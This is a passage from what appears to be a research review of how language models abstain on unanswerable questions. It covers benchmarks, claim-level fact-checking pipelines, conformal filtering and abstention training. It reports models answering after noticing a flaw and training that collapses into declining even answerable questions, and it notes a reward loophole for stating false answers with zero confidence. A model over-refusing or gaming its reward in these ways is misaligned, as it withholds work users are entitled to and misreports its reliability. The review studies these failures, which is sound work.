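| Unclear intent | 100% | 84.3% | 96.1% |
| Subjective | 85.7% | 92.9% | 100% |
| Missing context | 62.3% | 67.9% | 62.3% |
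| False premise | 55.6% | 59.3% | 66.7% |
| Stale | 73.2% | 35.7% | 19.6% |

These figures are rough. They appear to come from small samples, with as few as 14 subjective unanswerable questions and about 50 questions for several other kinds. Pan and colleagues also put the judge's accuracy at 82.3%, below the 88% Kirichenko and colleagues report. Still, all three models missed roughly a third or more of the questions with missing context or a false premise.

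The low scores on stale questions may be misleading. AbstentionBench counts these questions as unanswerable if their answers changed after the original models' training data ended. A newer model may have learned the new answer, and the benchmark would then penalise it for answering correctly. Gemini 3, which had the lowest recall on stale questions, also had the highest accuracy on that dataset, at 81.8%.

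The high scores for unclear intent probably don't carry over to questions like the one about the war. Those scores come from a dataset that mostly describes two people and asks which of them did something, without giving enough information to tell. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) tested replies in longer conversations and found that underspecified questions were the hardest for every model. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.79 on unanswerable questions and 0.34 on underspecified ones. Models tended to pick one plausible reading and answer it, even when instructed to ask for clarification.

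Models do better when they only have to notice that a passage lacks the answer. *SAGE-QA* (2026) tested eight systems on 10,000 questions with Wikipedia passages; half of the questions were unanswerable. The Claude model answered 8.5% of the unanswerable questions and the Gemini model 11.3%, while open models without extra training answered 29% to 51%. Gemini gave 283 more exactly matching answers to the answerable questions than Claude, so part of the difference between the two was Gemini's greater willingness to answer.

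### Noticing the problem and answering anyway

Reasoning models often recognise that a question is unanswerable and then answer it. Li and Gu measured this on 404 unanswerable questions with Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model. A judge first read only the question and the model's working, and found a problem explicitly identified in the working in nearly four out of five cases. The model still gave an unsupported answer in 42.7% of those cases. In the payphone example, it noted that the initial rate was missing, then assumed one and gave an exact price.

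On about a third of all the unanswerable questions, the model identified the problem but still failed to abstain. It failed to abstain on 53% altogether, so it had already identified the problem in roughly six of every ten failures. A short instruction to answer if the question was answerable and otherwise abstain raised correct abstention from 47.0% to 74.8%. Accuracy on answerable questions barely changed, falling from 90.6% to 90.3%. Much of the failure therefore happens after the model notices a problem, though even with the instruction it didn't abstain correctly on a quarter of the unanswerable questions.

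Liu and colleagues, whose probes could usually distinguish solvable from unsolvable maths problems, found that models can fail on the unsolvable ones by inventing the missing detail or by repeating themselves until they reach the length limit. When the researchers interrupted the repetitive replies and asked for an answer, the models could correctly abstain in more than half of these cases. The models could also usually explain what was wrong with the question, but this is weaker evidence because the request for an explanation revealed that the question was unanswerable.

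In Tsvilodub and colleagues' tests, reasoning models tended to write more for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, even though at most about the first quarter of their reasoning was enough to identify the missing information. The 83 human participants spent about the same time on both kinds of question. They also abstained more reliably than any of the reasoning models, but they had an easier task because they saw examples first and then chose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable".

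Du and Hu looked inside the network for the gap between noticing a flawed question and abstaining. In 11 models, a single direction in the hidden state separated valid from impossible maths and code questions before the model wrote anything, with an average AUROC of 0.94. This direction was almost unrelated to the one for refusing harmful requests, with a cosine similarity of 0.09. Son and colleagues had found a similarity of at least 0.70 between refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety. The results may differ because Du and Hu compared recognising a flaw with refusing, rather than two kinds of refusal. They also removed activity that answerable questions have in common, and without that step the similarity averaged 0.24.

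The signal can still influence what a model writes. When Du and Hu strengthened it in a Mistral model, the model began to treat up to 35% of valid code questions as invalid, while strengthening a random direction had almost no effect. A developer who only strengthened the signal would therefore make the model refuse some valid questions.

More reasoning doesn't reliably help newer models either. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested instructions for robots, each paired with an image, and found that GPT 5.4 abstained less at higher reasoning effort. Six models abstained on average 41.3% of the time when the object in the instruction was missing from the image, but only 2.6% of the time when the instruction could refer to several objects. The conversation tests showed the same weakness with ambiguity, though results may differ for factual questions.

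Models often write phrases that express doubt, and a program can detect these without access to the model's internals. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, compiled 102 phrases, such as "impossible to determine", that are typical of reasoning about unanswerable problems. One of their methods measures how densely these phrases appear when a model reasons about solvable problems, uses the measurements to set a limit, and stops the model if its reasoning on a new problem exceeds that limit. The developer chooses the maximum share of solvable problems on which the model may be stopped, such as 5%. That guarantee holds only if the new solvable problems resemble the earlier ones, and the method can't help when a model never writes such phrases.

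## Labelling an answer claim by claim

To sort a real answer into the four classes, a system has to take the answer apart and check the pieces. The full procedure has nine steps:

1. Split the draft into atomic claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone.
3. Set aside claims that no obtainable evidence could settle.
4. Retrieve evidence for the rest.
5. Judge whether the evidence entails or contradicts each claim.
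6. If no source states a claim, look for a derivation from things that sources do state.
7. Estimate how likely each claim is to be true.
8. Assign the class.
9. Rewrite the answer, keeping, qualifying or deleting each claim.

Step 3 saves searches. A system can also leave it until after step 6, which costs more but rescues claims that only looked uncheckable.

### A run on Harrow Mill

Suppose a user asks what happened to Harrow Mill, supplies the newspaper report and the register, and mentions that the owner confided in nobody and left no papers. The model drafts this reply:

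> Harrow Mill closed on 13 March 1931, putting 212 people out of work that day. By April it had no workers. Falling wool prices had forced the closure, a sad end for the valley. The owner had secretly wanted to sell. In 1920 the mill had employed 340 people.

The draft contains seven claims. To make them stand alone, the system replaces "it" with the mill's name and "that day" with the date, and adds the year to "April". It sets aside the claim that the end was sad, which is an opinion, and the claim about the owner's secret wish. A search for evidence on the other five finds a trade journal that reports falling wool prices but doesn't mention the mill. It finds nothing about 1920. The table shows the remaining steps; its confidence scores are invented.

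| Claim | Result of the check | Confidence | Class | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harrow Mill closed on 13 March 1931 | newspaper states it | 0.90 | supported fact | keep, name the source |
| 212 people lost their jobs there on 13 March 1931 | verifier accepts it | 0.92 | supported fact (wrong) | keep |
| Harrow Mill had no workers by April 1931 | follows from the register | 0.97 | conclusion | keep, show the inference |
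| Falling wool prices forced the closure | evidence leaves it open | 0.30 | hypothesis | qualify, name rivals |
| Harrow Mill employed 340 people in 1920 | no evidence found | 0.20 | no basis | delete |
| The owner secretly wanted to sell | set aside | – | unverifiable | delete |
| The closure was a sad end for the valley | set aside | – | opinion | delete |

The system then writes:

> The newspaper reports that Harrow Mill closed on 13 March 1931, putting 212 people out of work that day. The register lists nobody in April, so the mill had no workers by then. Falling wool prices may have forced the closure, but a fire or a foreclosure would explain it too. The mill's accounts might show which.

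The claim about the 212 people has the wrong label. It should be labelled a hypothesis, which a wages book could test. The register lists 212 workers in January, but neither document gives the number still there on 13 March, and some may have left in February. The verifier found the number in one document and the date in the other, and accepted the combination. The new answer is worse than the draft on this point because it attributes the number to the newspaper, which didn't print it.

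*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports the same kind of error in a real system, which treated some multi-part statements as single units and marked them as supported on partial evidence. One safeguard is to make the verifier quote a passage that connects the parts. In this example, it would find no sentence about job losses on 13 March to quote.

### Splitting the answer

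The earliest widely used tools for this work are FActScore, from 2023, and SAFE, from 2024. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) describes both and their faults. FActScore splits a biography into short facts and checks them against a source such as Wikipedia. It doesn't replace pronouns, so it can produce a claim about "his" film credits without naming the man. SAFE adds steps that clarify vague references and drop irrelevant claims, then checks the rest with Google Search. Both tools assume that every claim can be checked. SAFE, for example, extracted the claims "3.2 is a number" and "My grandpa assembled a TV".

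VeriScore, a tool built by Song and colleagues, extracts only claims about events or states that outside sources could confirm. It uses the neighbouring sentences during extraction, so it needs no separate clarifying step. Three raters compared its claims with SAFE's and preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, a Microsoft tool that also deals with ambiguity. Claimify first removes the uncheckable parts of a sentence. Then it looks for words or grammar with more than one reading. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" doesn't make clear whether both companies did both. If the context doesn't settle the reading, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. Otherwise it splits the sentence into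 claims and puts any context it adds in brackets, as in "By April [1931]", so readers can see what it inferred.

Metropolitansky and Larson compared extraction tools on 396 long answers from Microsoft's Copilot. The last column of the table combines two of their categories to give the share of claims for which restoring the missing context changed the verdict. The evidence for the verdicts came from Google Search.

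| Tool | Claims that follow from the answer | Checkable details captured | Uncheckable details left out | Verdict changed by missing context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% | 11.5% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% | 11.9% |
| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% | 12.5% |

The tools rarely invent claims, but they do miss some. VeriScore missed 44% of the checkable details, which matters more for labelling an answer than for scoring a model, because a missed detail stays in the answer without a label. All three tools also lose context. In one of Metropolitansky and Larson's examples, a man defends government regulation on a podcast about electric vehicles, and a tool extracts "John Smith supports government regulations". A checker might then find that he opposes regulating AI and mark the claim false.

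Claimify's developers produced these figures, using GPT-4o both to extract the claims and to grade them. They also checked samples by hand and disagreed with the model's entailment labels on 5 of 80 claims.

Splitting also has no natural stopping point. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" contains two claims, but a tool could also extract "California exists". Other statements lose their meaning when split, such as Song and colleagues' example that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) notes that studies conflict on whether splitting improves fact-checking, since splitting errors can lead to a wrong verdict. The evidence is more favourable for confidence scores. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*,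 Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found that scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences. One of the simplest methods did as well as more complex ones or better. It samples several other answers to the question and averages the probability that each entails the claim.

### Judging the claims

People who check claims against search results often can't reach a verdict. When Song and colleagues had three annotators judge 320 claims from model answers, 55% were judged supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. Some inconclusive claims were too vague to check. For others, no search result confirmed the connection between the claim's parts, as in the example of the 212 workers. Because so few claims were contradicted, VeriScore merges them with the inconclusive ones as "unsupported". This is convenient for scoring a model, but it gives false and inconclusive claims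 the same label.

Fatahi Bayat, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *FactBench*, keep them apart. Their pipeline, VERIFY, first labels each unit of an answer by type, such as fact, claim, instruction or disclaimer, and checks only the facts and claims. It refines its search query over five rounds and then marks each unit as supported, unsupported or undecidable. Their hallucination score for an answer is

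*H* = (*U* + 0.5*D*) / √*V*,

where *U* is the number of unsupported units, *D* the number of undecidable ones and *V* the number checked. It isn't a rate. An answer with one unsupported unit in four scores 0.5, and an answer with four in sixteen scores 1, though the share is the same.

"Undecidable" is a better label than "unsupported", but it would still cover both the claims about wool prices and the 340 workers of 1920. Only one of these is worth offering as a hypothesis, and a system needs the later steps of the procedure to tell which.

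*What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) sorted the errors of a small automatic verifier with a billion parameters. The verifier treated shared wording as support, failed to combine evidence from several sentences, and confused negations and dates. It also rejected claims because one part lacked explicit evidence, and made up justifications. Systems can also misjudge which statements are checkable. In *ContextClaim* (2026), 27% of the statements wrongly classed as verifiable were opinions or calls to action that mentioned real people or things the system could look up.

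Larger judges also make many errors. At the error rates reported in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge checking a draft of 23 claims, 5 of them unsupported, would miss one or two of the five and wrongly flag about three of the other 18. A system that deleted every flagged claim would remove nearly as many supported claims as unsupported ones.

### Deleting claims until an error rate is guaranteed

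Conformal prediction, a statistical method, can set a cut-off for deleting claims that guarantees a chosen error rate even if the confidence scores are poor. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, applied it to language models. A developer collects answers to *n* calibration questions, splits them into claims, scores each claim's confidence, and has people label the claims true or false. For each answer, the developer records the score of its most confident false claim, or 0 if it has none. Deleting everything up to that score would leave the answer free of errors. The developer then sorts these *n* numbers from lowest to highest and takes as the cut-off the one in position

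*k* = ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *α*)⌉,

where *α* is the share of answers that may contain an error and the brackets mean rounding up. In every new answer, the system deletes the claims that score at or below the cut-off.

For example, suppose nine calibration answers give 0, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.55, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. For a target of 80%, *α* is 0.2 and *k* is 8, so the cut-off is 0.70. The method works because a new answer from the same source is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the order, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. If it is, all its false claims score at or below 0.70 and the system deletes them. For a target of 95%, *k* is 10, but there are only nine numbers, so the system would have to delete every claim. A useful cut-off at 95% requires at least 19 calibration answers.

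With a cut-off of 0.70, the Harrow Mill answer keeps the closing date, the empty register and the mislabelled claim about the 212 people. Raising the target to 90% raises the cut-off to 0.90, which deletes the closing date, scored at exactly 0.90, but keeps the mislabelled claim, scored at 0.92. The guarantee applies to the share of error-free answers over many questions, so it doesn't protect any particular answer. The method also can't qualify a claim, so it deletes the wool-price hypothesis, which a reader might have found useful with the right label.

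Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 questions from each of three datasets. They labelled the claims by hand, counting subjective ones as correct, and scored each claim by how many of five other answers contained it. Deleting about half the claims raised the share of biographies without a false claim from under a third to about 80%. On Google search questions, deleting a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points. On maths problems, deleting about a tenth of the claims produced a similar gain.

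Filtering removed more text in later studies. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) applied a 90% target to GPT-3.5's answers to medical questions, and only 24% of the claims remained. Learning a better combination of four confidence scores raised that to 39%. They also let the guarantee vary from answer to answer, so that the system kept at least 70% of the claims in most cases but reported a lower probability. For a question about the shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee would have deleted almost the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee kept almost all of it. The reader then gets a nearly full answer, with a warning that it has more than a one in three chance of containing an error.

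Small models do worse still. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) reports results for models with 7 and 12 billion parameters at a target of 80%. The filter deleted more than 80% of each model's claims, including 82% and 81% of the correct ones. The guarantee held, but the confidence scores separated true claims from false ones so weakly that the filter had to delete most of the answer to meet the guarantee.

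### When the guarantee fails

The guarantee assumes that the calibration set and the new questions and answers are effectively random draws from the same pool. Even then, it holds only on average. In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests, the share of error-free answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across random splits of the data, which is a lot for a developer who has a single small calibration set.

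The average also hides differences between topics. Rubashevskii and colleagues used one cut-off for eight topics, with a target of 80% error-free answers. After filtering, 88% of the 12-billion-parameter model's answers about films were free of errors, but only 65% of those about artworks were. Their remedy predicts from each question's wording how strict the cut-off needs to be and rescales the confidence scores to match. This brought artworks up to 81% and films down to 80%. The average gap between a topic's result and the target fell from 6.5 percentage points to 0.9, and no more claims were deleted overall. Some unevenness will remain because exact guarantees for every individual question are impossible without strong assumptions about the data, as Cherian and colleagues point out.

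Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested what happens when the assumption fails by setting cut-offs on GPT-4's answers and applying them to the answers of smaller open models. The share of error-free answers could then fall below the target, especially in maths. Because an empty answer counts as error-free, they also recommend reporting how many answers still contain a claim and whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question.

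Reasoning needs a different method, because later steps depend on earlier ones. If a filter deletes the premise that the register is complete, the conclusion that the mill had no workers by April loses its support, even if that conclusion scores well. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes coherent factuality, which requires the remaining steps to form a coherent argument. This method offers a similar guarantee, but it assumes that the dependencies between steps are known, and often nobody has recorded them.

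### A pipeline for scientific claims

Abdaljalil and colleagues built a system that checks scientific claims condition by condition and can also abstain. A language model splits each claim into conditions and marks some as critical, meaning that the claim fails if any of them fails. A separate entailment model, the same in every test, judges each condition against the evidence. The system labels the claim as supported if the evidence supports every critical condition, refuted if the evidence contradicts any of them, and "not enough information" otherwise. It then abstains if its confidence is too low. For biomedical questions from the PubMedQA dataset, the system answers "yes" if the evidence supports at least one critical condition and contradicts none.

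They tested six language models and concluded that abstention matters more for reliability than the choice of model. Their figures give mixed support for this conclusion. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, withholding the least confident fifth of the verdicts lowered selective risk from about 60% to about 50%. On PubMedQA, it raised the risk for all six models, including from 44% to 46% for Flan-T5, the most accurate. Gains on PubMedQA came only at lower coverage.

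The system's confidence measure may be part of the cause. It uses only the critical condition with the largest gap between its support and contradiction scores. A claim with one well-supported condition and one that no evidence addresses would therefore get high confidence, even though the evidence doesn't settle it.

The SciFact test also can't show how well the system recognises claims that are true or false. When Abdaljalil and colleagues switched off the evidence check, the system returned "not enough information" for every claim and was right every time, so that must have been the correct label for the whole sample. The other accuracy figures fit this exactly. The full pipeline therefore recognised insufficient evidence in only about 40% of cases and wrongly supported or refuted the rest. Splitting claims also lowered accuracy on PubMedQA. With GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 35% to 55%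 when the system judged each question whole. Abdaljalil and colleagues defend splitting because it shows which part of a claim lacks support, but this helps with labelling only if the labels are right.

### Time and money

Checking every claim takes many calls to a model. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) counted them for VeriScore in *VERIFASTSCORE*. An average answer has 14 sentences and yields 23 claims, so it needs 14 calls to extract the claims, 23 searches and 23 calls to judge them. These 60 calls and searches take about 100 seconds. Searching five times for each claim, as in VERIFY, would take 115 searches. Song and colleagues report that SAFE's extra steps took 35 minutes per 100 claims with GPT-4, and that the standard instructions for those steps alone cost about $1.70. Those are 2024 prices, but the number of calls still grows with the length of the answer.

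Rajendhran and colleagues trained VeriFastScore, a model with 8 billion parameters, to extract and judge claims in one pass. It searches for evidence on each sentence of the answer before splitting the sentence into claims. VeriFastScore takes about 15 seconds per answer and is 6.6 times as fast as VeriScore. It gave the same label to 66% of VeriScore's claims and a different label to 18%, and it missed 15%. The overall scores still correlate at 0.80 because many of the differences cancel out. VeriFastScore is therefore good enough for comparing models, but less suitable for showing a reader which sentence to doubt.

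Small entailment models can also reduce computation. Chen and colleagues found that one with 184 million parameters filtered claims about as well as much larger language models. They report that it uses over 100 times less computation than gpt-oss-20b. Their estimates for a single call give a factor of only about 29, but it would rise to nearly 150 if the larger model scored each claim five times and the scores were averaged, as in some of their tests. Larger language models weren't reliably better scorers either. Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters did as well as the 32-billion version at keeping enough correct information to answer the question.

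### When the checker shares the model's errors

Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 to write the answers, split them into claims, score the claims and merge the ones that were kept. A misconception that such a model repeats in every sample will get a high score. Retrieved evidence helps, but a checker that would rate the claim true without evidence may count a vague passage as support.

Chen and colleagues ran the nearest test of this. They had GPT-5 nano rewrite true claims as false ones, and kept only the false claims that the model judged it might have produced itself. As they added more of these to the answers, the share of filtered answers without errors dropped sharply. But this also increased the number of false claims, which would break the guarantee even if the errors were easy to spot. To isolate the effect of shared errors, an experiment would have to compare these results with those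 from inserting the same number of false claims written by an unrelated model.

Adding such claims to the calibration set too restored the guarantee, provided there were enough of them, but left many more answers empty. The same should happen with real shared errors if people label the calibration claims. A confident falsehood in the calibration set raises the cut-off, so the system removes more text but still meets the guarantee.

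That protection disappears when a model does the labelling, because a misconception that the labeller shares with the answering model is labelled true and never affects the cut-off. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 nano to label claims, and Rubashevskii and colleagues used GPT-4o. Both teams compared the labels with human ones, but Rubashevskii and colleagues did so for only 40 claims, too few to reveal a misconception that affects one claim in a hundred. Using a different model as the labeller reduces the risk only to the extent that the two models make different errors, and models trained on much the same web text probably share some misconceptions.

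## Training a model to abstain and filtering its answers

A developer can train a language model to reply "I don't know" when it would probably be wrong. Alternatively, the model can draft an answer to every question, and a separate filter can score each draft and withhold those below a cut-off. The conformal method for deleting claims filters parts of an answer in this way, while the filters in this section release or withhold a whole short answer.

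### Fine-tuning on "I am unsure"

*R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early method for training a model to express uncertainty. The researchers had a model answer each training question once and compared its answer with the reference answer. They then fine-tuned the model on the same questions and reference answers, adding "I am sure" after the reference answer if the model had been right and "I am unsure" if it had been wrong. The fine-tuned model gives an answer and then states whether it is sure, and a system can treat "I am unsure" as an abstention.

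The R-Tuning paper concludes that declining is a general skill that carries over to new tasks, but its results on unfamiliar subjects were mixed. The results are given as average precision, which is high when a model's most confident answers are mostly right. On one set of facts about subjects left out of training, a model with 13 billion parameters scored 77 after R-Tuning and 64 after ordinary fine-tuning. A 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with R-Tuning, scoring 75 compared with 78 after ordinary fine-tuning.

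A later variant transferred much worse. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced the reference answer with "I don't know" whenever all 256 of a model's sampled answers were wrong. They trained the model on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. It declined 91.3% of the problems and got 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% right without the training. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier work in which abstention learned by fine-tuning also didn't carry over well to other subjects.

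### Rewarding abstention more than errors

Wei and colleagues' own method, TruthRL, uses reinforcement learning. The model writes several replies to each question, and another language model grades them. A right answer gets a reward of +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. Training makes a reply more likely if its reward is above the average for that question. An abstention is above average when wrong replies outnumber right ones, so training encourages the model to answer only if its chance of being right is above 50%, which is the correctness threshold for a penalty of 1.

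If abstentions also earn −1, the model gains nothing by abstaining. The table shows how the two reward schemes changed Llama 3.1 8B, which used retrieved documents to answer CRAG questions.

| | Right | Wrong | Declined | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 47% |
| Abstentions earn −1 | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 40% |
| Abstentions earn 0 (TruthRL) | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 26% |

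TruthRL more than halved the share of wrong answers and increased the share of right ones. On GSM8K, the model declined only 2.7% of the problems and got 84.6% right, so it avoided the over-refusal of the R-Tuning variant. It did less well on MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps. Wrong answers outnumbered right ones, sometimes only slightly, for both models that Wei and colleagues tested, with and without documents, so always declining would have scored higher under TruthRL's own scoring.

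### Rewarding accurate confidence

Training can also improve the score that a filter uses. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR, uses the reward

*y* − (*q* − *y*)²,

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. With a confidence of 0.8, a right answer earns 0.96 and a wrong one loses 0.64. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its average reward is highest when *q* equals *p*, and that highest value is *p*². The model therefore earns most by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability. Without the first *y*, the model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating zero confidence.

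The test of RLCR used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and questions that came with passages, some of which lacked the necessary information. Calibration error was 0.03 with RLCR, compared with 0.37 after training for accuracy alone, and accuracy was almost the same (62.1% with RLCR and 63.0% without). On six other datasets, RLCR's calibration error averaged 0.21, which is still large but lower than the 0.24 and 0.33 from separate classifiers trained to predict whether the accuracy-trained model was right.

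A filter depends mainly on how well answers are ranked, and RLCR improved this ranking less. Its AUROC on the training task was 0.69, compared with 0.72 for the average token probability of the accuracy-trained model's answers.

### Why trained answer rates collapse

Penalising errors during training can make a model decline almost everything, including questions it can answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, explain why. Suppose a model answers a question with probability *s*, which depends on an internal number *v* that training adjusts. In the simplest case, each step changes *v* in proportion to

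*s*(1 − *s*) × [*m* − *β*(*v* − *v*₀)].

Here *m* is the average score for answering the question, and *v*₀ is the value of *v* before training. The *β* term is an anchor, which developers add to keep a model close to its original behaviour.

The factor *s*(1 − *s*) multiplies both the reward and the anchor. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time, but about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. Once a model has almost stopped answering, the reward therefore barely pushes it to answer, even if answering would earn more, and the anchor barely pulls it back towards its original behaviour.

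This would do little harm if each question had its own *v*, because *v* would rise for questions the model usually gets right. But questions share the model's parameters, so if answering loses points on average over the training set, training the model to decline hard questions can also stop it from answering easy ones.

Che and colleagues produced this collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They tracked 500 held-out questions of a kind the model usually got right. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to below 0.01. When forced to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time, so it hadn't lost the knowledge. When they removed the reward signal from only the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and recovered only after more than 6,000 steps.

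TruthRL's algorithm can also cancel the effect of a larger penalty, because it divides rewards by their spread within each group of replies. If a group contains one wrong answer and otherwise only abstentions, a larger penalty increases the spread by the same factor, so a penalty of 9 has the same effect as a penalty of 1. When answers are this rare, the threshold is effectively 0.5 instead of the 0.9 that a penalty of 9 should produce.

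Che and colleagues designed the training sets for these experiments so that the model would lose points on average, and the model had to choose with its first token whether to answer or decline. TruthRL may have avoided a full collapse because its penalty is only 1 and its data were easier. With documents, Llama gave more right answers than wrong even before training.

*Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different team from R-Tuning's) reports a milder problem in TruthRL models trained with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. These rewards correspond to thresholds of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, so coverage should have fallen considerably as the reward rose. In eight of nine combinations of model and dataset, it varied by less than 5 percentage points. In the ninth, it rose from 38% to 46% instead of falling. Across the combinations,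 coverage ranged from about 20% on obscure facts to 92% on TriviaQA.

Wei and colleagues had more success with the same three rewards. On CRAG with documents, coverage fell from 85% to 66% as they raised the reward for abstaining. The difference may come from the documents, since Zhang and colleagues' models answered from memory. In either case, a developer has to train a new model to change the coverage, and can't predict the result well.

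### Comparing the designs at the same coverage

A trained model and a filter are hard to compare when they answer different numbers of questions. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a model that answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, and another that answers 80% and gets 90% of those right. The second might also reach 99% if it gave only its most confident answers. Zhang and colleagues therefore adjusted the filter's cut-off until the filter let through as many answers as the trained model gave, then compared selective risk.

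They also split the risk into parts. If *c* is coverage and *e* is the error rate of the original model when it answers everything, then

selective risk = *e*/*c* − *A* − *D*(1 − *c*)/*c*.

*A* measures answering ability, the number of wrong answers training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, all divided by the number of answers given. *D* measures distinguishing ability, the share of declined questions the original model would have got wrong. A filter leaves the answers unchanged, so its *A* is zero.

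The table applies this to their results for Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, scaled to 1,000 questions. Each system answers 727 of them, and the filter uses semantic entropy.

| | TruthRL | Filter on the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of the original model | 398 | 398 |
| Errors avoided by declining | 235 | 237 |
| Errors avoided by answering better | 45 | 0 |
| Errors left | 118 | 161 |
| Selective risk | 16.2% | 22.1% |

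The filter was slightly better at choosing which questions to decline, and TruthRL had lower risk only because training had improved its answers. The averages over three models and three datasets show the same pattern. With semantic entropy, 84.6% of the questions the filter declined were ones the original model would have got wrong, compared with 84.3% of those TruthRL declined. The filter's figure was 74.8% with P(True) and 59.5% with token probability.

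Declining at random would also avoid many errors, so these percentages are less impressive than they look. Random abstention would score 40% in the TriviaQA example and about 80% on a set of obscure facts. The close match with TruthRL is still informative, because both systems were tested on the same questions at the same coverage.

If better answers explain TruthRL's advantage, a developer could train a model for accuracy alone and add a filter afterwards. Zhang and colleagues call this TAPS, for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". They rewarded the model only for right answers, then used a probe to filter its answers. The table gives average selective risk at each abstention-trained model's coverage. Besides R-Tuning and TruthRL, it includes the method from *UCPO* (2026), which tries to prevent collapse by calculating credit for abstentions separately from credit for answers.

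| Method that sets the coverage | Its own risk | Probe on the original model | TAPS with a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

Filtering the original model's answers beat R-Tuning and UCPO on average. Only TruthRL did better than the filter, and TAPS had slightly lower average risk than TruthRL.

Across all three versions of TruthRL, TAPS's risk was 1.5 percentage points lower on average, and it was lower in 17 of 27 comparisons. But this advantage comes entirely from Qwen3 8B, a reasoning model, on which TAPS had the lower risk in all nine comparisons, by an average of 5 points. On the other two models, TAPS had the lower risk in eight of 18 comparisons, and its average risk was 0.3 points higher. The results therefore support the claim that TAPS is about as good as TruthRL, but they don't show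 whether its larger advantage on Qwen3 would hold for other reasoning models.

Training for accuracy can also damage the signals a filter relies on. For Llama 3.1 8B, this training often made token probability, P(True) and semantic entropy worse at ranking answers. The probe was less affected, probably because Zhang and colleagues refitted it after training.

### A selector that improved one dataset and failed on another

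A filter can also use a second trained model. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven et al.) compared two filters on the same drafts from Qwen3-14B, one using the original model's P(True) score, recalibrated on 500 answers, and the other using the trained selector described earlier.

On TriviaQA, the selector raised average coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. These figures combine results at thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, which the table shows separately. A filter scores better than a system that never answers only if its risk is below 35% at the 0.65 threshold and below 15% at the 0.85 threshold.

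| Dataset and threshold | P(True): coverage | P(True): risk | Selector: coverage | Selector: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, 0.65 | 40.2% | 23.0% | 41% | 16.2% |
| TriviaQA, 0.85 | 0.1% | 0% | 20.9% | 11.3% |
| NQ-Open, 0.65 | 21.2% | 63.2% | 14.7% | 45.7% |
| NQ-Open, 0.85 | 0.2% | 100% | 4.3% | 33.8% |

At the lower threshold, the two filters released about the same share of TriviaQA drafts, so the drop in risk reflects better selection. Almost all of the gain in coverage came at the higher threshold, where the P(True) filter released only two of 2,000 drafts.

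On NQ-Open, the selector's risk was above the limit at both thresholds, so it scored below always abstaining. Grading errors explain part of the excess risk. The selector's confidence scores, learned from TriviaQA, were also too high for the new questions. It still ranked the NQ-Open drafts much better than P(True) did, so recalibrating it on some NQ-Open answers might have fixed the problem.

Terven and colleagues also trained the model itself to abstain, using four versions of reinforcement learning. The best version answered 27.6% of the TriviaQA questions with a risk of 22.1%, which is worse than the selector on both measures. But which versions did better varied between training runs, and each run used only 504 questions, so they don't rule out that reinforcement learning can teach abstention.

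### Using prompts alone

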